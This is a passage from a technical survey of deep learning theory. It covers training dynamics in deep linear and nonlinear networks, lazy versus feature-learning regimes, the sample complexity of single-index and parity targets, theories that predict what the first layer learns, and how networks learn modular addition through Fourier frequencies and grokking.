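| Network | h₁ | h₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
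| A | 1.73x₁ | x₂ | 1.73h₁ | h₂ |
| B | 1.22x₁ − 0.71x₂ | 1.22x₁ + 0.71x₂ | 1.22(h₁ + h₂) | 0.71(h₂ − h₁) |
| C | x₁ + x₂ | x₂ | 3(h₁ − h₂) | h₂ |

In network A, each hidden neuron responds to only one input. Network B has the same hidden layer rotated by 45 degrees, which preserves every distance and angle between representations, but both neurons now respond to both inputs. Network C changes the angles. Its hidden layer represents the two inputs as similar, although they are unrelated in the task, so the output layer has to subtract the overlap.

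Gradient flow does not choose freely among these. With E = Σ − W₂W₁ for the remaining error, its equations are dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀE and dW₂/dt = EW₁ᵀ. The product rule then gives the same rate of change for W₁W₁ᵀ as for W₂ᵀW₂, namely W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂. Their difference

G = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

therefore stays constant throughout training. In the scalar case it is a² − b². Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that this holds for any differentiable loss and any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them.

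If the starting weights are tiny, G starts close to zero and stays there. Networks A and B have G = 0. For network C, the entries of G are −7, 10, 10 and −9, so gradient flow can reach it only from starting weights that already have that imbalance, not from tiny ones. When G = 0, the hidden layer is determined up to a rotation or reflection, which depends on the random start. Braun and colleagues show that these balanced solutions also have the smallest sum of squared weights. The sum is 8 for A and B and 22 for C.

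Weight decay removes the dependence on the initial weights because it makes G decay as e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, an imbalance takes about 230 units of time to fall to a hundredth of its initial size, much longer than the network in the example needs to learn its task. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the corresponding result for tensor networks, which include products of matrices: the weights are balanced wherever they settle.

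A single layer of a linear network thus reflects the task only in part. After training from small weights, the angles and distances between hidden representations reflect the task, and strong modes contribute more to them than weak ones. But what an individual neuron responds to depends arbitrarily on the random seed. After training from large or unbalanced weights, even the angles may be arbitrary, and the task reliably determines only the product of the layers.

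Comparisons between networks have the same problem. A common method uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. When Braun and colleagues tried it on linear networks, the score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. They also found a reason to prefer balanced layers that is unrelated to training. When the inputs are whitened, random noise in the weights harms balanced solutions least on average, but noise in the inputs does not favour them over more arbitrary ones.

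### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

The steps appear in many architectures. Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that any point where a narrow network would stop training also exists, usually as a saddle, in every wider network of the same design. Training can then move from one saddle to the next as the effective width grows. Each step adds a rank in a linear network, a kink in a ReLU network, a kernel (a small filter that scans the image) in a convolutional network, and an attention head in a simple attention model.

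The steps can have different causes. In linear networks, they occur because some modes in the data are stronger than others. In the attention models that Zhang and colleagues studied, they occur because some heads happen to start out larger and grow disproportionately fast. Simulations confirmed the different predictions that follow from these explanations. Giving all modes equal strength removed the later plateaus in linear networks but not in attention models. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in attention models, while adding neurons to linear networks made little difference.

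There are clear exceptions. Large random starting weights generally produce no steps. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, are nearly linear at first and start with rank-one weights, but nothing keeps the weights rank-one as training continues. Saxe and colleagues still found similar learning curves for a tanh network on the family-tree task, but warned that the agreement probably depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues analyze only two-layer networks in detail and rely on simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones.

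Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study deeper networks in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, but only the first step, in which the weights move away from zero. They prove that along the fastest route away from zero, the later layers are close to rank one, increasingly so with depth. The guarantee is weak for realistic depths, since the gap between the largest singular value and the others grows only with the fourth root of the layer's position. When they trained a six-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits, one singular value dominated in every layer after the first plateau, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second emerged towards the end of training. Even in theory, the early layers can be an exception. For eight points on a circle with alternating labels, the fastest route has rank two in the first layer, and training was more likely to find it in wider networks.

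With a smooth activation and a single output, the steps may merge. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that when the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, the network learns all of them together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the first saddle. This is less surprising given the linear theory, where a single output means that Σ has one row and so only one mode. They also show that the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth. Reducing the starting size from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times longer with two small layers, 10 times with three and 100 times with four.

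Conservation laws are also weaker in nonlinear networks. For ReLU networks, Du and colleagues prove only that training preserves the difference between the sums of each neuron's squared incoming and squared outgoing weights, which does not constrain the angles between neurons. For smooth activations, even this difference is only approximately conserved, though Rawal and DeWeese show that the error stays small throughout the first escape. The freedom in the hidden layer remains, however. Braun and colleagues repeated their elephant demonstration on a ReLU network trained on MNIST without changing the predicted class of any training image.

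The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, which sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to the same size. Muon, an optimiser used for language models, approximates spectral gradient descent. With spectral gradient descent, every weight in the two-mode example would grow at the same speed, so u = t² for both modes. The weak mode would finish first, at t = 1, and the strong one at t ≈ 1.73. So although gradient descent learns strong modes first, a model trained in another way may not.

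### From solvable cases to a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. The name comes from an analogy with physics, in which training moves a network through the space of its weights and gradients correspond to forces. The theory should predict measurable quantities from the equations of motion.

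Solvable settings are one of five kinds of evidence they offer. The others are limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, methods for separating the effects of different training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different models. One practical success is that, with the right scaling rules, engineers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a much wider one.

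They hope that interpretability researchers can also use such a theory to determine when their working assumptions hold, such as the assumptions that features correspond to directions in activation space and that they can be located in particular components. In a deep linear network trained from small weights, modes do correspond to hidden directions, but generally not to individual neurons.

The most obvious objection is that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large trained networks have existed for only a short time, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Another objection is that solvable models are primitive compared with a language model. They reply that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. The learning-rate result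 supports this, although it predicts good training settings rather than what a model has learned. They accept that the behaviour of a whole model matters too, and compare studying it to psychology, interpretability to biology, and learning mechanics to physics.

Some sceptics expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts will more likely stay involved, and add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The oversight argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting how fast AI's research ability will grow.

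Simon and colleagues answer the objection that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks by saying it needs both, and the deep linear network shows why. Its solution gives the order and timing of learning once the singular values of Σ are known, but it can't explain why images or text have the singular values they do. It also can't describe a network that learns a nonlinear function. The other standard solvable model, a network in the lazy regime, can do that, but its hidden representations barely change. At the top of their list of open problems, Simon and colleagues put finding a general, solvable model of a deep network that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its parameters.

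## A wide network that must find a few relevant directions

Suppose a network receives 1,000 numbers, but the correct answer depends on only one weighted sum of them. Training then has to find the weights of that sum and learn how the answer varies with it. Statisticians call such a target a single-index model:

y = g(z), where z = θ·x

The input x has d coordinates, θ is a unit vector, and g is a function of one variable. In a multi-index model, y depends on the projections of x onto a few directions. Most of the theory assumes that the coordinates of x are independent Gaussians, so the distribution of inputs is the same in every direction and only the labels carry information about θ.

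Unlike the deep linear network, this case involves a nonlinear function. We also know the right feature in advance, so we can easily tell whether a hidden layer has learned it by checking whether its neurons' weights point along θ or −θ.

### A network that is linear in its weights

If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

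Here w stands for all the weights, w₀ for their starting values, and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The expansion is a linear regression whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; w₀), one for each weight. These features depend on the random starting weights but not on the labels. The result can still be a nonlinear function of x because the features are nonlinear in x.

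Under gradient flow on the squared error, summed over the training examples, the chain rule gives the change in the output at any input x:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

The error on each example changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ), a measure of similarity between x and xᵢ. Such measures are called kernels, and this one is the neural tangent kernel, named after the paper by Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). As long as K stays fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution.

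To see why K stays fixed in a wide network, take m hidden neurons and divide the output by √m:

f(x) = (1/√m)·[a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x)]

The gradient for each neuron's weights is then of order 1/√m. If every neuron moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, each one changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. Together, the m neurons change it by about 1, which is enough to fit the labels. With 10,000 neurons, each hidden activation changes by only about 1%. The kernel hardly changes either, because it is an average over all the neurons. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarises a result by Jacot and his co-authors, who proved that for any fixed depth and bounded training time, the kernel converges to a fixed function as the layers widen. The network still learns a function in this limit, but it does not learn features.

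### Scalings that let features move

If we divide the output by m instead of √m, moving every neuron by 1/√m changes the output by only 1/√m. The neurons must therefore move by a distance of order 1 to fit the labels, and the learning rate has to grow with m, or this would take ever longer. Theorists call the infinite-width version the mean-field limit because it describes how the distribution of neurons changes, without tracking individual neurons. The maximal update parameterisation extends this idea to deeper networks by choosing each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that its features keep changing during training, however wide the layer is.

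Training therefore becomes lazy because of the output's scale, not the network's width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α to produce the required change, and the model is nearly linear over so short a distance. This explains the contrast between output factors of 0.1 and 30 in the 200-neuron experiment described earlier. Simon and colleagues adapted that experiment from one in which Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights. Changing the output factor is equivalent to changing the size of the starting weights for this kind of network, because scaling all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ². So going from 0.1 to 30 is like starting with weights 17 times larger.

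In 100 dimensions, the network's test error grew with the size of the starting weights until it matched that of the linearised model. Adding neurons did not help under the lazy scaling, which uses the factor 1/√m, and test error was high at large widths. With the factor 1/m, test error stayed close to zero.

The same team also trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training, and 61.7% and 56.7% with lazy training. This comparison exaggerates the value of feature learning, because the lazy networks were so hard to optimise that they classified only 61% and 55% of their training images correctly. Another group's linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, reached 77.4%, and a method with random, untrained features reached 84.2%. Lazy training may also describe some practical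 cases, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to it during fine-tuning, when a finished model is trained further for a task.

### How many examples a cubic needs

Index models give a cleaner measure of what feature learning is worth, namely the number of examples needed. Take g(z) = z³ − 3z, the third Hermite polynomial. The first two are z and z² − 1, and when z is Gaussian, Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, compare the rates for several methods. For this target they are:

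| Method | Examples needed | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, including lazy networks | about d³ | a billion |
| Gradient descent, each example used once | about d² | a million |
| Gradient descent with reused examples | about d, times powers of log d | thousands or more |

These are growth rates without their constants, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude.

The first rate comes from the number of different cubic terms, which is about 167 million for 1,000 variables. A kernel with no preferred direction can't concentrate on the few combinations that matter, so it needs enough data to estimate practically all of them.

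A network that learns features has to find only θ, which has 1,000 coordinates. Getting started is difficult because a random neuron's overlap with θ, the cosine of the angle between them, is about 1/√d, or 0.03. If the target's first nonzero Hermite term has degree p, the average gradient towards θ is proportional to the overlap to the power p − 1. For the cubic, that is about 0.001, while the random part of each example's gradient is of order 1. Over n examples, the signal adds up to 0.001n and the noise to about √n, so the signal exceeds the noise after roughly d^(p−1) examples, or a million.

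Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) made this argument rigorous in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and named p the information exponent. They also found that, except in the easiest tasks, training uses almost all the data on this initial search and finishes quickly once the overlap is clearly above zero.

Reusing data helps because the labels contain more information about θ than their correlation with the inputs shows. For the cubic, y is uncorrelated with z, but a label above 2 can occur only if z is above 2, so averaging the inputs with such labels would reveal θ. Cubing the labels also works, because the average of z·y³ is 324, not zero. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any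 transformation of the labels can achieve. The cubic has an information exponent of 3 and a generative exponent of 1. The generative exponent of a polynomial is never more than 2.

Gradient descent can transform the labels itself if it reuses examples. Suppose a neuron with activation σ has weights that start at zero and takes two steps on the same example. The first step adds a multiple of y·x to the weights. At the second step, the neuron's input is therefore c·y for some constant c, and the gradient contains y·σ′(c·y)·x, which includes a nonlinear transformation of the label. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that two passes over the same batch are enough to find many directions that a single pass misses. Lee and colleagues then proved the near-d rate for all single-index polynomials.

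Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, trains the two layers one after the other, and uses activations built from Hermite polynomials, but they also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on the cubic. With reused data, the network reached a low test error using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. With fresh data, its neurons failed to find θ even after far more examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends the near-d rate to typical targets with several directions, again with layer-by-layer training.

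*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate can move gradient descent from one exponent to the other, so the middle row of the table is not fixed. Even when the generative exponent is low, very noisy labels can make efficient learning much harder, according to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026).

Some functions are hard for every known efficient method. Damian and colleagues prove that when the generative exponent k is above 2, two broad families of algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples, although an exhaustive search needs only about d. For one of the families, the result depends on an unproved conjecture. They also construct smooth functions with any chosen exponent.

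### A threshold for hard directions

Rates like "about d" leave out constants that matter in practice. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate the constant for two-layer networks in which only the incoming weights are trained. It is the ratio n/d at which the network starts to find the relevant directions, as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together.

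They call a direction easy if some transformation of the labels correlates with it, possibly once other directions are known, and hard otherwise. If y is a typical symmetric function of z₁ and z₂, the sum z₁ + z₂ is easy, but the difference z₁ − z₂ is hard because swapping z₁ and z₂ leaves y unchanged. Gradient descent can find easy directions within a few steps, but Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps finds hard ones as d grows.

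After the early steps the network is near a saddle, and further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector. Gradient descent can follow one of these eigenvectors partly along a hard direction if there is enough data, but otherwise none of them points that way.

For y = z², a single neuron with the smooth activation GeLU needs n/d of about 6.0, or 6,000 examples at d = 1,000. A more suitable activation reduces this to 3.6, and a method designed for the problem needs only 0.5. In simulations with d from 1,000 to 4,000, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted values. The network is inefficient because its weights determine each example's influence on the Hessian poorly. Early training makes this worse, raising the threshold from about 4.35 at the random start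 to 5.85 after ten steps, during which the neuron learns nothing about θ and only fits peculiarities of the training data.

The theory also accounts for a form of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In simulations with d = 5,000, the neuron never learned θ at n/d = 5. It learned θ only after about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 steps at n/d = 15, and with hardly any delay at n/d = 50. Montanari and Wang prove the result about the Hessian. They hypothesize that it governs the later stage of training, and the simulations support this.

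### Parity and staircases

In the sparse parity problem, each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. A network can express this function with k ReLU neurons, because the product depends only on the sum of the k coordinates and switches sign whenever the sum changes by 2. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so without noise, Gaussian elimination can find the k relevant coordinates from little more than d examples.

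This is much harder for gradient descent. Let x₁ to xₖ be the relevant coordinates, and consider a neuron's weight on x₁. Since x₁² = 1, the average gradient for this weight is proportional to the average of x₂·x₃·…·xₖ·σ′(w·x), which is nonzero only if σ′(w·x) correlates with the product of the other k − 1 relevant coordinates. With random starting weights of about 1/√d, this correlation is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 50 and k = 4 it is about 0.003, and for d = 1,000 and k = 10 it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the same calculation as for the cubic, the signal exceeds the noise only after about d^(k−1) examples. Transforming the labels doesn't help here, because a label takes only two values, so a straight line can fit any function of it.

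The problem becomes much easier if the target includes intermediate steps, as in

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first term immediately gives the weight on x₁ a strong gradient. As that weight grows, σ′(w·x) starts to vary with x₁, so the second term produces a strong gradient for the weight on x₂, and then the third does so for x₃. Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors call such targets staircases. The difficulty depends on the largest number of new coordinates the network must find at once, which they call the leap. The leap is 1 for this staircase, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. Training proceeds in steps, as in a deep linear network, but here each step requires the one before.

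### Predicting the first layer

These results show when a network finds the relevant directions in problems where we know what they are. For real data we don't, but there may still be a rule that connects the weights to the learned function. Let W be the first layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron. The matrix WᵀW shows how strongly the layer as a whole responds to each input direction. To measure how much each direction matters to the output, one takes the gradient of f with respect to the input and averages the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over the data. This is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and co-authors proposed, conjectures that

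WᵀW is proportional to AGOP^s

for some power s. (In deeper layers, the layer's own input takes the place of x.) A layer should thus respond most strongly to the directions that most affect the output. In a single-index model, the gradient of the target always points along θ, so a network that has learned the target should have first-layer weights along θ as well.

Evidence for the ansatz comes from fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. The ansatz also gives a learning algorithm, the recursive feature machine, which fits a kernel method, computes the AGOP of the result, uses it to stretch the input space, and repeats. On parity problems with d = 50, the algorithm picks out the two, three or four relevant coordinates, so a kernel method can learn features if its kernel is adapted.

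Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an equation that they can prove, known as FACT. Suppose training uses weight decay of strength λ and has converged, so that the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ))·Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ.

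The scalar network f(x) = abx from the previous section satisfies both rules. With weight decay it settles at ab = a² = b² = s − λ, where s is now the strength of the target. The remaining error is −λx, so the right-hand side of FACT is (1/λ)·λ·(s − λ) = s − λ, which equals a² and b². The AGOP is (ab)² = (s − λ)², and its square root is also s − λ. In a deep linear network with L layers, the ansatz needs the power 1/L, whereas FACT has no power to adjust.

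The two can also differ almost completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with squared activations on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly all the inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0), where the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so these two dominate the AGOP. But the network must learn the whole function to fit the rare other inputs, and the smallest-norm solution puts most of the weight on x₃ and x₄ because their product has the larger coefficient. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

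They chose this dataset to make the ansatz fail. The difference is small on ordinary data, though FACT generally matched the weights better in five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When used to build recursive feature machines, the two performed almost equally on 120 tabular datasets, with average accuracies of 85.2% and 85.1%, compared with 83.7% for a fixed kernel.

FACT is more reliable because it rests on fewer assumptions, but it explains less. It holds wherever the gradient is zero, including in a network whose weights are all zero and which has learned nothing. It can't be used to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. It also matches the weights well only near the end of training.

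### How further layers build new features

To predict which features appear, one has to return to the early stage of training. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, do this for networks with many layers. Consider a neuron with tiny weights w that receives the representation h from the layer below. Expanding its average gradient to first order in w leaves two terms. One is the average of y·h, which pushes all neurons along the same line. The other is Cw, where

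C = average of y·hhᵀ

The second term makes the weights grow exponentially along the eigenvectors of C, fastest along those whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude. The sign of the eigenvalue doesn't matter, since a neuron's outgoing weight can be positive or negative. For y = z² − 1 with Gaussian inputs, C is on average 2θθᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is θ.

Neural Low-Degree Filtering turns this into an algorithm that needs no gradient descent in the hidden layers:

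1. Compute the average of y·h and the matrix C from the current representation, starting with the input.
2. Keep the averaged direction and the eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and discard the rest.
3. Mix the kept features with random weights and apply the nonlinearity. This gives the next representation.
4. Repeat for each layer, then fit the output weights.

The random mixing represents the random starting weights of real neurons. If the approximation is right, a trained layer selects a few meaningful directions, but each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of them, as in a deep linear network. Dandi and colleagues also suggest that surplus width is useful because it provides many candidate features to search through, although only a few are selected.

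Depth helps because a relationship that is complicated in terms of the input can be simple in terms of the features already found. In one solvable example, the first hidden stage consists of d^ε quadratic functions of the input, where ε is a small positive number. The second stage is a quadratic function of those, and the label depends only on this second stage. A fixed kernel needs about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. The layered method finds the first stage from about d^(2+ε) examples, after which the second is an easy quadratic problem in few dimensions. With d = 100 and ε = ½, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples. On this account, a network that can represent such a composition compactly can learn it only if every intermediate stage also has a simple, detectable correlation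 with the label.

Dandi and colleagues also tested the method on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. Applied to pixels, it produced colour and edge filters like those in the first layers of trained image networks. It matched or outperformed gradient descent with little data or short training, but gradient descent did better with more of both. When they trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the predicted features during its turn. This layer-by-layer pattern disappeared when all layers trained together.

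That difference matters because the derivation assumes layer-by-layer training. It also assumes vanishingly small starting weights, with each layer's much smaller than those of the layer before, and it keeps only the first terms of the expansion. For the cubic target y = z³ − 3z, the averages of y·x and y·xxᵀ are both zero, so the algorithm's first step finds nothing in the raw inputs, however much data it has. Ordinary gradient descent, however, can find θ by going over the same examples repeatedly. Dandi and colleagues list extensions that would bring the theory closer to real networks, including repeated passes over the data and corrections to earlier layers once later ones have learned something.

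## A network that learns modular addition

In an index model, researchers know beforehand which direction the hidden layer should find, but with modular addition they know only the correct answers and have to work out from the weights how a network computes them. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and must output a + b modulo p, which is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Most experiments use a larger p, usually a prime.

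Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's place and zeros everywhere else. This encoding does not show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Because only p² input pairs are possible, a network can memorise the ones it trains on without learning any arithmetic.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported grokking in networks that they trained on parts of small tables like this one. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen entries long after they had fitted the training entries, and the smaller the training set, the longer this took. The delay can be very long. In one run by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a network learning division modulo 97 fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps and generalised after about 79,000. (A learned penalty that favours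 regular representations cut the number of steps more than tenfold.)

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the best-known analysis of a grokked network, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used p = 113 and a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It had a learned 128-entry vector, or embedding, for each number, followed by one attention layer with four heads and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network had memorised these pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it took around 10,000 to get nearly all the others right.

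### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. These two values place the number on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to p.
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values and combine the products, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
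3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights combine these into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network does this for a few frequencies at once and adds up the cosines. The candidate with the highest total is its answer.

For example, if a = 100, b = 30 and k = 1, one step on the circle is 360°/113, or about 3.19°, so the two angles are 318.6° and 95.6°. They add up to 414.2°, which is 54.2°, or 17 steps, past a full turn. This matches the correct answer, 130 − 113 = 17, and the network needs no separate operation for the remainder.

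A single frequency would be enough if the network could compare scores with perfect precision. But for k = 1 the neighbouring answer scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015. Changing k doesn't help, because it only changes which answer comes second. For k = 14, the closest rival is eight steps away, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113, and the lead is again 0.0015. Several frequencies together do much better because they have different rivals. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give:

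| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 step off | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 steps off | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 steps off | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The last row is the strongest of all the wrong answers, so the lead has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41.

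### Checking the interpretation

A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, first revealed the frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably large in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores over all input pairs and all candidate answers.

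The edits are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing every frequency except those five lowered it by 70%. The output weights read almost exclusively from ten directions in the space of the 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Four more runs with other random seeds passed the same checks, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

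Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured the loss with only those frequencies available, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, even though its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only at the end of this gradual process, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

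It is less clear whether weight decay is essential. Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked without some form of regularisation, but *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking in a simpler network trained with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in generalisation to a mismatch in how training and test loss vary with the size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression. So grokking alone does not show that a network has learned an elegant algorithm.

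### Weights one can write down

Gromov showed that a network with one hidden layer and the activation z² can add in this way, and gave the weights explicitly. The input to a neuron of frequency k is cos A + cos B, where A = 2πka/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. Squaring gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

Only the last term depends on a + b. The neuron's outgoing weight to answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the last term contributes the same multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) in every neuron of frequency k. The unwanted terms have phases that differ between neurons, so they largely cancel in the sum.

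Trained networks came close to this solution. Their weights formed waves, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The networks were somewhat more accurate than Gromov's formula with random phases, because training had arranged the phases to cancel better. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar periodic weights in a network with 5,000 hidden neurons that learned to add four numbers modulo 11.

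### Why training chooses waves

Other weights would also give correct answers, so the existence of Gromov's solution doesn't explain why training finds it. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on the margin. For each pair of input numbers, the right answer's lead is its score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and the margin is the smallest lead over all pairs. Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without improving the solution, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. With very weak regularisation, the network with the lowest total loss has the largest margin.

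Averaged over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the lead is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j)

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of its weights for a, b and the answer, and j runs over the frequencies. This is a sum of products of three factors, while the limit on the weights applies to their squares. If a neuron puts its whole budget of 1 into one frequency, it gets 1³ = 1. If it splits the budget equally between two, each amplitude is √½ and it gets 2 × (√½)³ ≈ 0.71. Specialising is therefore better.

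Together, however, the neurons should cover every frequency. If all 56 frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, so no wrong answer comes closer to the right one than the others do. Morwani and colleagues prove that in every maximum-margin network, each active neuron has a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron.

The proof assumes one hidden layer with squared activations, at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), and all p² pairs as training data. It also assumes a measure of weight size that adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the neurons were nearly pure, typically with about 90% of their power at one frequency. The theorem describes the best solution but does not prove that gradient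 descent reaches it, though the trained networks came close.

The transformer used five frequencies, however, where the theorem requires 56. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the difference depends on the architecture. A network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learns all the frequencies, but adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, which then grows only logarithmically with the modulus. They also proved that a few random frequencies usually suffice. By their bound, when p = 113, four frequencies have a probability of at least one half of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of its score. For a modulus of a million, twelve are enough.

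### Which frequencies come first

Margin maximisation concerns the end of training. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, study how a two-layer network gets there from very small starting weights. Like a deep linear network, it learns in steps. Their theory divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. Two phases alternate:

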